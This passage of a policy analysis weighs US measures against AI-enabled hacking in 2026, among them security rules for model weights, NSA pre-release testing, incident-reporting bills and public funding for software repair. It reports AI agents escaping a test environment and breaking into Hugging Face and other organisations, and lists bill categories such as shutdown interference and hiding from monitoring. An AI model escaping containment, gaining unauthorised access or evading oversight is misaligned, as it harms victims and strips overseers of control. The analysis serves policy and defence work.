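Box-ticking would still improve basic precautions. Microsoft would have found its old signing key in 2021 if someone had been required to confirm every year that the company had replaced all its keys. Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026 included a badly configured website system, which a routine check could have caught. A checklist is much less useful against a state that looks for whatever the list leaves out. To test defenses against such an attacker, a regulator could hire skilled testers to try to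 steal a developer's model weights and judge the developer by how far they got. All four approaches can include such tests, but only regulation could compel every frontier developer to undergo them.

### Whether standards favour large firms

Security has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small firms. A programme that costs $20 million a year would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 percent for one with revenue of $100 million. Some small American companies have given up defence work because they could not afford to follow the security rules. Flexible standards don't necessarily help, because they require a company to assess its own risks and justify its choices, which small health care providers have struggled to do.

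It makes more sense to base the duty to protect a model on what the model can do than on the developer's size, and to help small developers meet that duty, for example with free government penetration tests. A start-up with 60 employees and a very capable model would be an attractive target for thieves, and its weak security could harm as many people as a large company's. The usual approach, however, is to ask less of small firms. California's publication duty, for example, applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

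Few small firms would face the strictest rules at present, because few can afford to develop a leading model. A company that can raise the money for one can probably raise another $20 million for security. As training gets cheaper, smaller firms will be able to build models that only the largest can build today. By then, however, an equally capable model may be free to download. Nobody would then need to steal the small firm's model, and an exemption like the EU code's would spare the firm the cost of protecting it.

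## Measures that reduce both problems at once

Congress passes few laws on technology, so it makes sense to look first for measures that help with both unpatched hospital software and poorly guarded model weights, though governments can also deal with the two separately.

A measure reduces both problems if it limits the harm people can do with models that are already available and also helps keep new models within the rules that govern them. Installing the March patch at the hospital does only the first. The gateway company can do both by rewriting the faulty part of its code, because an AI developer may use the same gateway.

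### Testing before release, with a warning to defenders

A government that tests a new model's hacking ability before release can find out whether the model needs tighter safeguards. It may also learn which flaws the model can find in common software. If it reports these flaws to the software makers, the fixes will also protect against older models that could find them.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 makes this testing voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA) develops classified tests and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with what the order calls "other trusted partners". The 30 days come before both software makers' early access and public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence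 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The president had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the review mandatory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to review it and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would stop the NSA from blocking a model by doing nothing, but if the NSA had too few testers,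 it would let models through unexamined.

Review takes time that defenders could have used. Suppose, as before, that software makers need 90 days to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit, and that operators then patch half of the remaining systems every 60 days. Suppose also that attackers get a comparable model from another developer four or seven months after this one is finished, whatever the government does. The table shows how many systems are still unpatched when attackers get that model if software makers have to wait for the review to end.

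| Length of review | Attackers arrive after 4 months | Attackers arrive after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 25% |
| 30 days | 100% | 35% |
| 60 days | 100% | 50% |

The government could avoid this drawback by telling software makers about flaws as its testers find them, or by letting the makers use the model during the review. The June order requires neither. It created a clearinghouse for flaws but doesn't direct the NSA to share what it finds in model tests with the clearinghouse. The NSA also has a reason to withhold some findings, because unfixed flaws can help it spy on foreign networks. As MeriTalk describes it, the mandatory review leads to recommendations for the model's developer, so the gateway company wouldn't learn from them that it had a flaw to fix.

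Mandatory review does better on the control test because a careless developer can't opt out. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace it, since they lack the capacity and the security clearances. In practice, though, voluntary review may be closer to mandatory review than it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order sets up substantial machinery for review even though taking part is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the government used separate powers to impose export restrictions in response to a reported way around the safeguards of two Anthropic models. Anthropic switched the models off as a result, and the restrictions lasted until 30 June (Aspen Digital, 2026). Competitors that saw this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

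Neither approach would have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Most of them ran an unreleased OpenAI research model, and a review before release does not stop a model from escaping during testing.

Officials also may not know how to run such reviews well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a similar plan from OpenAI because the methods for its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, do not yet exist. The objection is weaker for hacking than for most other risks, since British and American government testers already measure how far models get in simulated attacks.

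### Reporting incidents to people who can act

When a developer reports an escape or a theft, officials have a chance to respond before more harm follows. If the report also reaches the victim and the makers of the software involved, they can stop others from using the same route. Three bills in the House would require developers to report, and Anthropic has written its own draft.

| Proposal | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
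|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, all outside testing | 15 days | Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, certain deception of the developer, or harm from a catastrophic risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk | Commerce |
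| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, theft of weights, certain dangerous capabilities, and near misses | 7 days | Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Major safety incidents | 72 hours for outside evaluators who find an imminent risk | Commerce |

OpenAI could probably have argued that the first of these bills did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have relied on that phrase. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a second difficulty, that the bill covers systems offered to third parties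 and most of the agents ran an unreleased model. This difficulty is less certain, because the text applies that condition to the company, and OpenAI would meet it through its public models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, so it would be odd if it didn't cover the breach.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) fits the breach better. Its "loss of control" category has no exemption for tests, and it covers unreleased models if their training used enough computing power. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and recommends that Congress write this into the bill. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of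 Rep. Obernolte), one of the sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited that week's escape as a reason to act, which suggests that she, at least, expected the bill to cover it.

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) excludes behaviour that a developer brings about solely through a test designed to produce it, provided the model isn't in public use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act if it were. OpenAI designed its test to produce hacking, but not hacking of other companies, so the exclusion probably would not have applied.

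For Anthropic's draft, the answer depends on what counts as a major incident, which the summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) does not define. The draft would let a court halt a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed caused harm on that scale. The rules would apply to both Anthropic and its largest competitors.

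The event that triggers a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and told the public the next day, sooner than any of these bills would require. But it had discovered on 4 July that agents had taken over its package store. If that discovery counted as a reportable loss of control, the FRONTIER Act's deadline would have fallen on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed testing. The seven-day deadline would have fallen on 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face, and the 15-day deadline on 19 July, after the attack was over. California's current deadline for critical safety incidents is also 15 days, according to Counsel Stack.

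Even a report on 7 July might have changed nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally, unless officials later require more by regulation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill gives the new office no money and no power to demand documents. An official who received the report could have asked OpenAI whether it was safe to resume testing, but could not have forced it to answer. The Kill Switch Act allows subpoenas and investigations, but its longer deadline would have made them useless in this case.

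The three break-ins by Anthropic's models, which attacked real organisations while apparently treating them as part of a simulation, are harder to fit into these categories. The models followed their testers' instructions, so the incidents are hard to call a loss of control in the ordinary sense. Nobody stole weights, and the harm was far below a billion dollars. The FRONTIER Act therefore might not have required a report. A simpler rule would cover such cases by requiring developers to report whenever their models gain unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not it happens during a test.

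The reporting provisions in the three bills don't require the developer to tell the victim. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and a confidential report to the federal government would not have alerted them. The FRONTIER Act lets members of the public file reports, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack on it to the same office that was supposed to receive OpenAI's report. If both reports had included technical details, such as the internet addresses involved, officials might have made the connection before the companies did on 20 July.

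Software makers also need to know which flaws an escaped agent used. Other companies run the package store that OpenAI's agents broke into, and its maker couldn't fix the flaws until it knew about them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would keep reports confidential and publish anonymous totals once a year, starting by January 2028. Those totals won't help anyone fix a flaw, so to pass the damage test, the bill would need to let officials send technical details to software makers immediately, without naming the developer if necessary.

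### Public money to repair shared software

AI developers and hospitals use many of the same components, including Linux, network gateways and small, little-known open-source libraries. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of a machine through a published Linux flaw. Fixing a flaw in one of these shared components protects hospitals from criminals using free AI models. It also closes a route that an agent could use to leave a developer's network or a thief could use to enter it.

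Fixing individual flaws is the cheapest form of repair. In its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA paid teams to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 70 flaws planted in open-source programs and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied fixes for 11 of them. The cost per task leaves out the years of work behind the systems, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the results suggest that writing a fix need not be expensive.

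Someone still has to check each fix and release it. Maintainers had yet to fix 4,458 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. At three days per flaw, fixing them all would take one paid engineer about 61 years and cost roughly $12 million at $200,000 a year. At ten days per flaw, it would cost about $41 million. These assumptions are rough, and a newcomer can't safely change a program he doesn't understand. Even so, both amounts are small beside the $2.68 billion that Senate appropriators proposed for CISA. The June order sought grant money for detecting flaws, which would add to the backlog.

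Germany has tried paying for maintenance directly. Its Sovereign Tech Fund gave the PHP Foundation roughly €200,000 in 2023 and later commissioned a security audit of the language's core code. In 2025 the auditors reported 27 findings, 17 of which affected security. The budget limited them to the most critical parts of the code. The audit did not uncover the two flaws behind PHP's emergency fix, which came to light only in October 2026.

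Rewriting software in a memory-safe language removes a whole class of flaws. If the gateway had been written in Rust, for example, failing to check the length of a name would ordinarily have stopped the program instead of letting an attacker overwrite the neighbouring memory and take control. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. A government with limited money could also write its new code in safer languages, and rewrite old code only where outsiders can reach it, such as the part of a gateway that reads login names. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, which began in 2024, funds research on translating old C code into Rust automatically. If that works on large programs, rewriting will become much cheaper.

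The strongest method is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program does what its specification requires. In DARPA's HACMS programme, engineers put verified software on an unmanned helicopter. Hired attackers who started with control of one part of its computer could not break into the rest. The operating-system core used in that work, seL4, had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years, so formal proof makes sense mainly for small pieces of code that the rest of a system depends on. One candidate is the code that keeps an AI agent inside its test environment. AI tools may reduce the work of writing proofs, but people would still have to check that the specification describes what they want.

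Public repair would not have stopped the ConnectWise attackers, who used a stolen credential, or corrected the faulty key checks at Microsoft. OpenAI's agents also relied on passwords and keys that people had left exposed. Public repair therefore passes the damage test more clearly than the control test. Aspen Digital lists several projects that already scan and patch open-source code, including Alpha-Omega and Patch the Planet, but notes that most do not include the US government or give maintainers a share in running them. Letting maintainers help set priorities might make them less likely to ask for fewer reports.

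### How the main measures score

The scores below apply only if governments carry out each measure competently. They show which problems a measure addresses, not how large its effect would be.

| Measure | Less damage from available models? | More control over new models? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, with warnings to software makers | Partly. The fixes also block older models, but only for flaws the tests reveal. | Yes, if mandatory, though it misses models that developers use only internally. |
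| Incident reports from developers and victims | Partly. Others can close the same weakness if officials pass on the details. | Yes. Officials hear of thefts and escapes they might otherwise miss. |
| Public money to repair shared software | Yes. One repair protects everyone who installs it. | Partly. It closes some routes through a developer's network, but not stolen passwords. |
| Product security rules and liability | Partly. New products improve, while old ones stay in use for years. | Partly. AI developers buy some of the same products. |
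| Patching deadlines for federal agencies | Yes, for those agencies. | No. They don't bind AI developers. |
| Early access for selected defenders | Yes. The fixes last after attackers catch up. | No. Each new member gives intruders another way to reach the model. |
| Staff and tools for small operators | Yes. They have the most unpatched systems and the least help. | No. They don't hold frontier models. |
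| Security requirements for model weights | No. Attackers already have the available models. | Yes. A thief who can't copy the weights can't escape the rules. |
| Emergency shutdown powers | No. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. | Partly. An order reaches only machines the developer controls. |

A measure that reduces both problems may not be the best use of money. Hiring a third network staff member would help the hospital more than an incident report filed in Washington, and fixing software can't make up for a developer letting too many people copy its weights. Measures that reduce both problems are most attractive when they cost little, as with warnings based on tests the government already runs.

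### Whether to restrict models or harden systems first

Aspen Digital argues that Washington has concentrated on restricting models when it should be helping critical infrastructure defend itself, and that restrictions lose their effect as open-weight models catch up. It cites Niels Provos, a security engineer who reproduced findings from Mythos using weaker commercial models and a good harness, the software that connects a model to tools and memory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to find when you know it exists. Stronger evidence comes from British testers, who put leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind on hacking.

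Defenders also have authorized access to their own systems, more computing power than most attackers, and far greater numbers, but restrictions can waste these advantages. Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful models and harnesses, with worked examples and training, because inexperienced operators can't tell real findings from false ones. Nguyen also doubts that new mandates or regulators will help. He wants the Office of the National Cyber Director to list, within six months, the assumptions that federal and infrastructure security depends on, such as the assumption that every login belongs to a person.

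The best case for restricting models first starts from Aspen Digital's own figures. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of about 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The median time to fully fix a flaw in the KEV catalog has risen from 32 days to 43. If repair is this slow, giving more people models that find flaws will add to the backlog, and defenders need time most of all. Restriction is the quickest way to give them that time, and it is easier to reverse than a release. Gottheimer adds that officials need to see what a model can do before it reaches users, and that voluntary testing can't guarantee this.

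But a restriction delays only attackers who can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, and it can also shut out defenders. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face during its investigation, and the June export order cut off allied users who had done nothing wrong. A delay also does little good if operators don't use the extra time. Gottheimer seems to accept this, since he wants Congress to give CISA the staff and money to help hospitals and water systems.

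Restricting models and patching faster seem to reinforce each other when the head start is short. Under the same assumptions as before, extending a four-month head start by a month lowers the share of unpatched systems by 21 percentage points if operators patch half of the remaining systems every 60 days, and by 25 points if they do so every 30 days. Extending a seven-month head start by a month lowers the share by 7 points for the slower operators but only 3 for the faster ones, who have already patched nearly everything by then. Since present estimates of the open-weight gap start at four months, a government that restricts models has more reason to pay for faster patching.

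Frontier AI and cybersecurity measures compete for room in a bill. In June, the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act had four titles, including one on frontier AI and one on cybersecurity, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. When the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, they kept the frontier AI part and dropped the cybersecurity title. That may have made the bill easier to pass, but it removed the part that would have concerned organizations such as hospitals.

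### The bills in December 2026

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the session ends. If it isn't, he will be well placed to reintroduce it, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

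The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is likely to return in a different form. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is expanding its incident reporting provisions and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the version they introduced would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's new outline would override only weaker state laws. Lieu also opposes a federal limit on how strict state rules can be, and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

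Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department the only federal authority able to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security shut one down. Anthropic's draft, which was still private in early November, would leave the decision to a federal judge.

The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Mandatory review is the hardest of these measures to enact, because President Trump's order ruled out using its framework to require government clearance for new models. Democrats would normally need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if every member voted. Warning software makers about flaws that the NSA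 finds in its voluntary tests would not need a vote in Congress, since the president could order it himself.
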